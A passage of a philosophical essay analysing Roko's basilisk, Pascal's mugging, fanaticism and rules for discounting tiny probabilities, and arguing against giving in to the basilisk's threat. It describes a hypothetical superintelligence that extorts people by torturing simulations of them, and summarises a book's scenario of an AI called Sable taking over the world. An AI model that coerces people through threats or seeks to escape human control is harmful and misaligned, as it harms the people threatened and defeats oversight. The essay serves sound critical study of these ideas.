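The norms might also exclude humans. The LessWrong thread suggested that superintelligences could agree not to harm one another while caring about humans no more than people care about the microbes they kill with soap. Commenters on Critch's essay worried that agents may gain less from cooperating as they become more powerful, and that humans may not be advanced enough to count as members of the society that sets the norms, or may already have shown by their treatment of animals that they are a species that doesn't cooperate. Another commenter feared that most civilisations at humanity's stage accidentally create AIs with goals unlike their own, and that those AIs make up most of the society.

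These are good reasons not to rely on such norms for protection, but they are weaker as a defence of the basilisk. People kill microbes when they wash their hands, without wondering which ones could have done more to help them. An AI that cared as little about humans would still need a motive for torturing particular people.

### What complying would change

A LessWrong user worried about a similar threat from aliens complained that the many-gods objection only makes things worse. He reasoned that if every possible demand comes from one agent and its opposite from another, he should expect to be tortured whatever he did.

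He is right that imagining B does not remove A, but to decide whether to comply, she only needs to know how complying would change her chances. Suppose a third agent, C, has a 50 in 100,000 chance of existing and punishing her whatever she does, and A and B each have a 27 in 100,000 chance. Her expected loss is now 77 if she refuses and 78 if she complies. C raises both figures by 50 but leaves the difference between them at 1, so although she may find C frightening, it gives her no reason to do anything.

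The same user suggested that acausal traders could divide their efforts among many possible agents according to how likely each one is. This can work when the agents' demands are compatible but fails when they are directly opposed. If each punishment is proportional to what she did, then doing half of what A wants gives her a loss of 27.5 in the case without C, halfway between the losses from refusing and complying. A compromise of this kind can never be better than the better of those two options.

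He was most afraid that simply understanding such threats might make him a target. If so, he cannot undo it and can only decide what to do next.

Rival agents may also reduce the danger. As another user told him, nobody can coerce a person who has no idea what they want. If the possibility of B leads her to refuse A, A gains nothing by punishing her. If she was never going to help A, B has nothing to deter.

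## Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Suppose for now there are no rival agents. If a person compares average losses as before, a large enough harm makes complying worthwhile (P9), even when the harm is very unlikely.

Suppose the sacrifice counts as a loss of 1, and a year of torture is at least that bad. In the common version of the basilisk, the torture lasts for billions of subjective years, so the harm is at least a billion. At the illustrative probability of 27 in 100,000, the expected loss from refusing is at least 270,000, so complying looks far better. Even at a probability of 1 in 100 million, the expected loss would be at least 10. For refusing to be the better choice, a sceptic would have to show that the probability is below one in a billion, and the chance of a mistake in her own reasoning makes such a low figure hard to defend.

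### Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic can justify giving money to a stranger with an absurd story. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

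Yudkowsky needed a number this large to outweigh the penalty that Occam's razor puts on complex hypotheses. In a common mathematical version, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI would follow the arithmetic because it lacked the human instinct to dismiss the stranger.

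Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a reward. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values each further happy day as much as the last. He gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

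10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100

Pascal expects to gain 100 days for the price of one, and he hands over the wallet.

### Why the basilisk is a different case

The basilisk's harm is enormous, but physics limits it, because an AI that tortures simulated people has to run them on whatever matter and energy it can reach. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) very loosely estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, which is tiny compared with the numbers he had in mind in 2007. He thinks stakes of around 10⁸⁰ cause no trouble for ordinary reasoning about probability. He says the same about Bostrom's mugger, since he would readily put the chance of meeting such a being below 1 in 10¹⁸.

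The basilisk is also much more probable than the mugger's story, on the illustrative figures. A chance of 27 in 100,000 is 2.7 trillion times the probability Pascal assigned to that story. The user who started the long LessWrong thread on acausal threats rejected the comparison with Pascal's mugging because people really do expect a superintelligence to exist. Yudkowsky has complained that people now call any high-stakes proposal a Pascal's mugging, when the fault in Pascal's wager is its low probability. But a mugging doesn't have to involve magic. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) asks for a pint of beer in a quiet pub, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect it.

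The mugger has a better case than the basilisk in one respect, because he has actually made a threat. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2007 post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger said so, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is very weak evidence, but it could be decisive with enough lives at stake. No AI has threatened the person who fears the basilisk, so her only reason to connect refusal with punishment is the argument for P5 and P6.

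### From one year to a million in twenty steps

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that any rule that avoids paying the mugger has other odd results.

In the story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and adds hardly any risk. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

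Beckstead and Thomas note that the argument also works in reverse, for harms. To reach probabilities like the basilisk's, it doesn't need such extreme numbers. Suppose a woman thinks that doubling the length of a torture always makes a prospect worse, even if the probability falls by a third. The steps then go as follows:

| Steps taken | Length of torture | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 100% |
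| 1 | 2 years | 67% |
| 2 | 4 years | 44% |
| 10 | 1,024 years | 1.7% |
| 20 | about 1 million years | 0.03% |

By her own standard, each step is worse than the one before. It seems to follow that a 0.03% chance of a million years of torture is worse than one year for certain, so she should accept the year to avoid the risk. The 0.03% chance is close to the basilisk's 27 in 100,000, and a million years is a thousandth of a billion years.

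She could accept this conclusion and continue to smaller probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that any chance of a payoff, however tiny, is better than a sure thing when the payoff is large enough. Other philosophers call nearly the same view fanaticism.

She could instead reject one of the steps. This is easy in the table, because removing a third of the risk is a substantial improvement. But the devil can make the reductions as small as he likes. To stop him, she must eventually hold that a minute reduction in probability makes up for any increase in the torture, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity.

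Her remaining option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Each step would then be worse than the last, but the final prospect would not be worse than the first. Someone with such circular preferences may prefer another option whichever one she picks. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to become more confident that transitivity fails.

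### A limit on how much harm can matter

The most natural way to be timid is to limit utility, the measure of how much an outcome matters, so that extra years count for less and less. If no reward could be worth more than a million happy days, Pascal would keep his wallet, because a million days times 10⁻¹⁶ is far less than one day.

A limit on how bad a harm can be is less useful against the basilisk because the basilisk's probability is higher. At 27 in 100,000, refusing is better only if the worst possible harm is less than about 3,700 times as bad as the sacrifice. In Roko's version, the sacrifice is all of a person's disposable income for life, and someone might think that no torture could be 3,700 times as bad as that. That is much harder to believe if the sacrifice is only a small donation.

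Any limit also has strange results near the top. Suppose ten billion (10¹⁰) extra years of happy life are already very close to the limit, and you must choose between two bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The additional years in B add almost no value, so one second of misery can make A the better bet. If the badness of suffering has a similar limit, a person should let a possible torture grow from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years to avoid one second of misery elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to accept, since later years of a bad life don't seem to matter less than earlier ones.

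A limit on the total value of the world also makes present choices depend on distant events. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have only trivial value. A woman who fears the basilisk for her own sake can avoid this problem by limiting only how much her own life matters to her, but she would still have the problem with the coin.

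### Ignoring small probabilities

Another approach is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, partly because of the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in such games will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He calls his alternative Nicolausian discounting. According to the blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the name honours Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the idea in 1714.

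Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an example of a threshold below which probabilities are ignored. On the illustrative figures, the probability of punishment is about 1 in 3,700, well above that threshold, so the basilisk counts in full. But the 5% for P5, the AI's motive, looked too high once bluffing was taken into account. If P5 is only 0.1% likely, the probability of punishment falls to about 0.5 in 100,000, and she can ignore a billion years of torture completely. A threshold high enough to exclude the original figure would also let a patient ignore a 1 in 5,000 risk of dying in an operation.

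A threshold rule also needs some way to decide what counts as one possibility. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule of this kind inescapably depends on how a person divides the possibilities up. The basilisk illustrates this well:

| How she divides the case | Probability of each part | With a threshold of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, "an AI punishes me" | 27 in 100,000 | It counts |
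| 100 equally likely AI designs, each of which might punish her | 0.27 in 100,000 | She ignores all of them |
| 360 monthly decisions, each adding equally to the risk | 0.075 in 100,000 | She ignores the risk every month |
| Seven premises, taken one at a time | 5% to 80% | Every premise passes |

The danger is the same in every row. Under the approach in the last row, almost any argument would pass. A chain of 100 premises, each with a 50% chance given the others, would pass at every stage, although the chance that all of them are true is less than 1 in 10³⁰. In the second row, she is supposed to feel safer the more kinds of AI she can think of that would punish her.

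The monthly decisions resemble car trips. If the chance of a fatal crash is 1 in 10 million per trip, a driver who ignores risks that small will never wear a seat belt, even though her chance of a fatal crash over 50,000 trips is about 1 in 200. She could apply the threshold to her lifetime risk instead, but then she needs a reason to add up the risk over her lifetime rather than over a year or across everyone's choices.

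Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved rule they call tail discounting. It ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores, except to break ties, any outcome for which the probability of something at least that bad is below the threshold. It treats the best outcomes the same way. The rule adds together the probabilities of the hundred AI designs if their punishments are equally bad, so treating them as separate outcomes makes no difference.

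However, the improved rule makes unrelated dangers matter. Suppose the AI's punishment has a probability of 0.5 in 100,000, which is below the threshold, and there is also a 2 in 100,000 chance of something even worse that she cannot affect. The chance of an outcome at least as bad as the punishment is then 2.5 in 100,000, so under the rule the punishment counts in full and she should comply. The rule also gives absurd weight to small differences in probability near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

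Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post, tries to base a principled threshold on an unstated assumption behind expected utility theory, but describes its definition as still a little arbitrary.

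### Probabilities that fall as the stakes rise

Bostrom's Pascal is more sensible at first. He thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall that fast. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, because each person in that position is so heavily outnumbered by the people affected. If N lives are at stake, the initial probability that you are the one who decides should be roughly 1 in N. The expected number of lives at stake in your decision is then about one, however large N is. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

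He objects that it can make a person ignore overwhelming evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), then tears open the sky above the alley and displays a giant image of himself. The victim still refuses, because no evidence that could enter a human brain would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. A few days later he rejects a colleague's simple and well-supported theory of dark energy because, if true, it would let humanity's descendants create a googolplex of people.

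A partial solution is to multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake before dismissing the claim. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected number of lives saved rises from about one to about a billion, whatever number the mugger names, so paying him five dollars is reasonable. Yudkowsky found this "overly clever", because the victim pays while still practically certain that the mugger is lying. He would rather conclude that his original probability was wrong. He also wanted to combine the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, and still considered the problem wide open.

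*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising reply to Beckstead and Thomas. It includes the caveat that lowering the probability of large stakes would still leave some long shots worth taking.

Hanson's penalty does little against the basilisk, which threatens one person rather than a vast number. One could extend the penalty to the years of that person's life. If she will live for a billion years, almost all of them under torture, only about one century in ten million comes before the punishment. She should be surprised to find herself in that century, but she can see that she is by looking around. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people who live early enough to affect the whole future of the universe. Their position is extremely rare, but ordinary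 experience is enough to show them that they are in it.

There is another reason for the probability to fall as the threatened torture gets longer. A commenter under the 2007 post observed that even a mugger with real power over many lives would do better to exaggerate that power. Anyone retelling the basilisk can easily make the threatened torture longer, but the AI would have to run the simulation for longer to carry it out. Someone who won't give in to a threat of a million years is also unlikely to give in to a threat of a billion, so the AI would gain little from the extra time.

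How much this matters depends on how quickly the probability falls as the punishment gets longer. Suppose one year of torture has a probability of 27 in 100,000. If every tenfold increase in length halves the probability, a billion years has a probability of about 1 in 1.9 million and an expected loss of more than 500 years of torture, so she should comply. If every tenfold increase divides the probability by 20, the expected loss from a billion years is less than one millionth of a year. A longer punishment might use a negligible share of the resources of an AI that controlled a universe, which favours the slower fall. But a person who responds to every tenfold increase also gives the AI a reason to make the punishment longer.

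### Accepting fanaticism

A few philosophers think long shots can be worth taking. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, and that it would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

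He agrees that this is counterintuitive, but thinks intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. He also argues that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism may need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt before she can choose between the two charities, although nothing she does will affect the ancient Egyptians. In some cases she would know that, whatever she learned about the past, she would then prefer the long shot, yet she would not prefer it now. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* later defended the argument about Egypt against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

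Fanaticism has its own problems with the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value although every actual result is finite. Someone who accepts fanaticism would give up whatever they won from one game to play another, although the second game is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. They imagine our descendants spending nearly everything they have on looking for an infinite payoff, while becoming ever more certain that none exists, when they could have built a utopia.

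Someone who rejects fanaticism may still end up acting like a fanatic. Suppose a woman is 99% confident in a theory with a limit on utility and 1% confident in one without a limit. If she treats doubts about value like any other doubts and averages the two theories, weighted by her confidence in each, the average has no limit either, because 1% of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. With large enough stakes, she will act like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows from the axioms of expected utility theory and the assumption that she accepts any ranking on which all her theories agree. She could avoid it by acting only on the theory she finds most probable.

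A fanatic may have little interest in Roko's AI. If she cares only about herself, any chance of eternal punishment outweighs a billion years of torture, including the chance that an older religion is right about hell. If she cares equally about everyone, her own torture hardly matters. A billion years is 10 million centuries, and Yudkowsky's estimate for the reachable universe was 10⁸⁰ centuries. If a century of torture counts as much as a century of happy life, she should accept certain torture to raise the chance of filling the universe with happy lives by more than 1 in 10⁷³. She might still give all her money to AI research, or to preventing it, but the AI's threat would have almost no effect on her decision.

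### When the size of the harm stops mattering

When a rival agent is included again, complying is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment for refusing (*p*) exceeds the chance of punishment for complying (*q*) by more than the cost divided by the harm. The table keeps *p* at 27 in 100,000 and the harm at a billion, except where there is a limit.

| How she treats large harms and small probabilities | No rival | *q* = 26.9 in 100,000 | *q* = 27.1 in 100,000 |
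|---|---|---|---|
| No limit and no threshold | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Harm never counts for more than 10,000 | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harm never counts for more than 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The leverage penalty would not change the first row, since it barely affects a threat to one person. Limits and thresholds settle the question on their own only if they are strict enough to cause problems in ordinary cases. A moderate limit still makes the argument for complying easier to defeat. With harm capped at 10,000, *p* has to exceed *q* by at least 10 in 100,000, so a rival about two-thirds as likely as the first AI is enough to justify refusing.

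Without a limit, a difference of 0.1 in 100,000 between *p* and *q* is worth 1,000 times the sacrifice, so what she should do depends on which is larger. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a coincidence if such probabilities balanced exactly, and that even if they did, the mugger's words would tip them one way. Barrett opposes fanaticism, but *In Defence of Moderation* also says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if all chances of infinite value cancelled out. He concludes that fanatics would have to spend their lives looking for tiny asymmetries.

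They are probably right that *p* and *q* are not exactly equal. But the mugger's words are at least some evidence of which is larger, and we have no such evidence in the basilisk's case. Longer torture makes it more important to know which AI is more likely, but doesn't make it easier to find out.

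## When a long speculative argument should not guide action

Someone who cannot tell whether *p* or *q* is larger has not refuted the basilisk argument. She may doubt every premise after P1 and still have no decisive objection to any of them. The user who started the long LessWrong thread on acausal threats was in this position. He wanted one reasonably clear reason not to worry that would hold however deeply he had gone into the subject, and none of the many replies gave him one he trusted. P9 therefore depends both on the size of the harm and on whether a person may decline to act on an argument she cannot refute.

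### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann says many arguments about future technology go wrong before anyone calculates anything. A typical argument begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. In between, people stop treating the possibility as a mere possibility.

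Nordmann's clearest example is about immortality. He accepts that if people ever learned to stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he objects to shortening that conditional into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

The basilisk can be shortened in the same way. If an AI will punish people who didn't help it, and nothing comparable will punish those who did, then people may well have a reason to help. But that condition contains nearly all the argument's premises. Someone who feels obliged to donate after reading the argument has accepted its conclusion and forgotten how much has to be true first.

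Nordmann also complains that such arguments reverse the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence, but people who decline to prepare for radically enhanced humans have to explain why. In the basilisk's case, someone who doesn't want to give her money away has to find the flaw in the argument. Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource. In his example, machines that might one day read thoughts distracted ethicists from deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' moods and movements when he wrote.

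The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important ethical projects. In her view, people should concentrate on whatever does the most good, and they cannot determine that just from how speculative a scenario is. She pointed out that under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

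That is a good reason to plan for rare disasters. Applying it to the basilisk without restriction brings back the threat of a billion years of torture. But Roache was defending attention to improbable futures, which people can give without doing what somebody in one of those futures would want.

One of the claims Nordmann criticized shows a risk of following his advice. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that it is a big assumption that human-level AI will not exist in 2050, so people should consider the possibility that it will. Nordmann took this to mean that people should take seriously anything they cannot rule out, and he called the prospect "incredible". He was right that failing to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's date for something close to human-level AI, if it comes this century, is also 2050. People who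 followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have lost years they could have spent thinking about it.

### One chain or many perspectives

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more practical account of when to hold back. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker works out what to do from each of several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain one can count.

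Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar. She then cuts the space charity's figure by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the space charity still comes out ahead because so many future lives are at stake.

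The same adjustment does not change the basilisk argument's conclusion. With no rival agent, a billion years of torture at the illustrative probability gave an expected loss of at least 270,000, against a sacrifice of 1. Dividing that loss by 8,000 leaves about 34, so a sequence thinker should still comply.

A cluster thinker would start by asking how robust each perspective is. Karnofsky uses "robustness" for something like the odds that a view would stay the same if one had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. He admits that the definition is not precise. Here is one way she might lay out the basilisk:

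| Perspective | What it favours | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no rival agent | Complying, by a huge margin | Low, since a slightly likelier rival reverses it |
| Whether the AI does better by bluffing | Refusing | Moderate, since nobody has a proof |
| Refusing threats as a policy | Refusing | Moderate, since decision theorists disagree about it |
| What people who take acausal trade seriously do | Refusing | Moderate, since many belong to one community |
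| The certain cost in money and time | Refusing | High |

The second and third rows share some assumptions, so together they should count for less than two independent perspectives. The fourth relies on a remark in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, whose author knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, don't worry about extortion and mostly get on with their daily lives. She still refuses even if she gives these three rows much less weight.

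Suppose someone retells the story with a trillion years of torture. The sequence thinker's expected loss rises from 270,000 to 270 million. The cluster thinker's conclusion stays the same, because the first row already favoured complying as much as it could and is no more robust than before. To persuade her, someone would have to make the argument less uncertain. Karnofsky describes telling people "I see no problem with your reasoning" while still giving it little weight, and he says that showing him that an argument has no obvious flaws is not the way to change his mind.

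Cluster thinking is different from ignoring small probabilities. A cluster thinker doesn't have to say that the AI's punishment is less likely than 1 in 100,000, or give it any probability at all. Karnofsky says that the method does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones.

One bad probability estimate can make a long argument seem much stronger than it is. Robin Hanson, for example, listed ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If just one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the product of all ten is at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out an equally unlikely condition would cause a similar error.

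Karnofsky also asks what a drunk person should do on discovering an argument for jumping from a height. She could lower her estimates to allow for being drunk, but she would be guessing at the correction with the same impaired mind. A rule never to jump because of such an argument would be safer. Someone who has been frightened of the basilisk for weeks has much the same difficulty correcting for her fear.

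The rule can make a decision insensitive to very large stakes. In a comment under the essay, Robert Wiblin imagined that the donors believe the solar system is all that exists and narrowly prefer the other charity to the one working on space colonisation. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. If the donors had already given the importance of space the highest possible mark, the discovery would not change their choice. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead, who later co-wrote the paradox about the devil's tickets, wanted a procedure in which a conceivable nuclear meltdown could outweigh a collection of minor points about rudeness and company policy.

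Karnofsky replied that leaving the decision unchanged could be perfectly rational, depending on the details. Wiblin's objection is still serious, because limiting the weight given to uncertain arguments will sometimes mean discounting a large number that is correct. It has less force against the basilisk, because scientists had discovered the extra galaxies in Wiblin's story, whereas anyone can multiply the threatened torture by a thousand just by writing a larger number.

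### Convincing arguments and common sense

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander defends the blunter habit of refusing to be persuaded by arguments on a subject he cannot judge. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the rebuttals to those as well. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but one traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and they could not all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts the professors' view whatever arguments he hears against it.

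He defends this with Bayes' rule. Being convinced by an argument changes the odds that it is sound by this factor:

Pr(it convinces me given that it is sound) / Pr(it convinces me given that it is unsound)

If 90% of the sound arguments in a field would convince a reader, and so would 90% of the unsound ones, then being convinced by an argument multiplies her odds that it is sound by a factor of 1, so it is no evidence. If only 30% of the unsound ones would convince her, the factor is 3. That is some evidence, but it only raises odds of 1 to 10,000 to 3 to 10,000. The same reasoning applies to failing to find a flaw, which is informative when the reader is an expert but much less so when she is new to decision theory and would probably miss a flaw if there were one.

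Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and limits the habit to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The basilisk is plausibly one of these arguments. He says he has never heard anyone coherently refute Pascal's mugging or Bostrom's argument that we may live in a simulation, and has never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly.

A law student commenting under the essay added a historical example. While researching eugenics, he found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent when the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, and he gave no reasons. He may have had good reasons, or he may have been lucky. The case shows that a person can be right to resist an argument without answering it, but Butler's silent dissent would have looked the same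 if he had been wrong.

A participant in the long LessWrong thread made a similar appeal to common sense, arguing that when an abstract argument is strange, compelling and hard to evaluate, it can be rational to fall back on what most people would do. The participant reasoned that emotions such as anxiety can make an idea feel plausible, and that common sense is a default that has kept most of humanity relatively sane. The thread's author replied that this means trusting one intuition over another because more people share it. He said majorities are often wrong, especially about things humans did not evolve to deal with, such as a superintelligence.

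Common sense has no record of predicting superintelligences, but it does have a record of predicting how things go for people who reorganise their lives around an elaborate argument that few others accept. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that overly complicated human plans usually don't work. So common sense can be a poor guide to what the AI will do and still be a decent guide to whether a frightened person should give away her savings.

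### Why the same rules need not dismiss other warnings about AI

Any of these rules, if used carelessly, would also lead people to dismiss warnings that deserve a hearing. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He also concedes that people who never learned his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are the only ones who can discover that a universal assumption is wrong. Warnings that advanced AI could escape human control sounded weird for a long time, so a rule that allows someone to dismiss the basilisk might also allow her to dismiss those warnings.

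In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) was not convinced. In his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, he says he thinks the conclusion depends on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its builders intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence. Like the basilisk, the book's argument is a chain of speculative claims, but it differs in three ways that matter for action.

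The book gives several reasons to expect superintelligence: the stated plans and profit motives of AI companies, the prospect of AI automating AI research, and the absence of any physical law against it. The last is weak by itself, since Nordmann warns against confusing what physics allows with what people can build, but the others don't depend on it. Nordmann's approach could even accommodate the book's warning about superintelligence. He says one can recognise reasonable extrapolations without judging the scenarios themselves, for example by seeing that they underwrite research people are already funding. That now holds for superintelligence, but not for an AI that tortures people who failed to fund it. The evidence that powerful AI is coming supports P1, while P5 and P6 both still rest on logical decision theory.

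People can also check some of the claims along the way. Kraus mentions chatbots that have encouraged delusions, which is evidence about how well companies control what they train. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. Kraus found parts of it implausible, such as the developers doing no real safety testing, and people can compare those parts with how AI companies behave.

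The most important claim may be impossible to check safely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone provide little evidence about one that could, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus doubts that the two kinds of AI differ so sharply. The problem is worse for the basilisk, because after P1 there is almost nothing to observe until the AI either punishes people or leaves them alone. Researchers could test whether existing AI systems punish past refusals in simple games, but they would learn little about a superintelligence from the result.

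Some responses make sense even if the warning is wrong. Kraus suggests that companies guard their models better against theft, that biological laboratories tighten their security, and that cheap AI models monitor more capable ones. Tighter laboratory security would also hinder human terrorists. The basilisk argument calls for helping an AI to exist sooner for fear of what it will do otherwise, and that has no such separate justification. If the argument is wrong, the money and effort are wasted, and if the AI is dangerous, they have made things worse for everyone else. Karnofsky thinks that the more harm an act does in the near term, the more robust the case for its distant benefits has to be.

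By these standards, the book's warning deserves action, but its strongest claims don't automatically meet them. Kraus considers it premature to be nearly certain of doom, as Yudkowsky was when he told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to research that could lead to superintelligence. That would be expensive if they are mistaken, so it needs stronger support than a small precaution such as better laboratory locks. Kraus adds that uncertainty shouldn't reassure sceptics either, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

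### Thinking without acting

A person can decline to act on an argument and still think about it. Nordmann is hostile to speculation, but he does not object to Descartes' evil demon. He says philosophers take such scenarios seriously enough to learn from them but not seriously enough to believe them. Nordmann and Rip (2009) renewed the warning against speculative ethics in *Mind the gap revisited*. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* later defended speculation, arguing that it can bring out neglected values, reframe an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. A person can get all three benefits by thinking about a scenario, without doing what it recommends.

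The basilisk has been useful because it makes people ask whether a threat can work without a signal and why bluffing might serve the threatener better than following through. Both questions could matter for AIs that can read each other's code, and people can study them without donating anything.

Karnofsky similarly uses sequence thinking to explore an idea and cluster thinking to decide what to do about it. He thinks most of the world needs more sequence thinking, because people find new ideas by following a chain of reasoning past the point where it sounds normal. He even acts on some ideas he expects to be partly wrong. When he helped to start GiveWell, he believed many of its founding assumptions were probably mistaken, but the founders would discover the mistakes by doing the work and could tolerate being wrong. Someone who donates out of fear of the basilisk learns nothing comparable,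 because she would see the same result whether or not an AI was ever going to punish her.

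## How LessWrong and others responded, and what happened to people who took the argument seriously

Yudkowsky's reply to Roko's post began, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He then wrote, in capital letters, that nobody should think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and all its comments within four hours.

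In his reply, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for removing Roko's post. It might give people nightmares, and it might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out threats against anyone who had imagined them in sufficient detail, though he doubted anyone had. In the comment announcing the deletion, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he considered reason enough to delete it even if everything in it was false. Roko mentioned that, before he published the idea, someone at the Singularity Institute had already worried about it to the point of nightmares.

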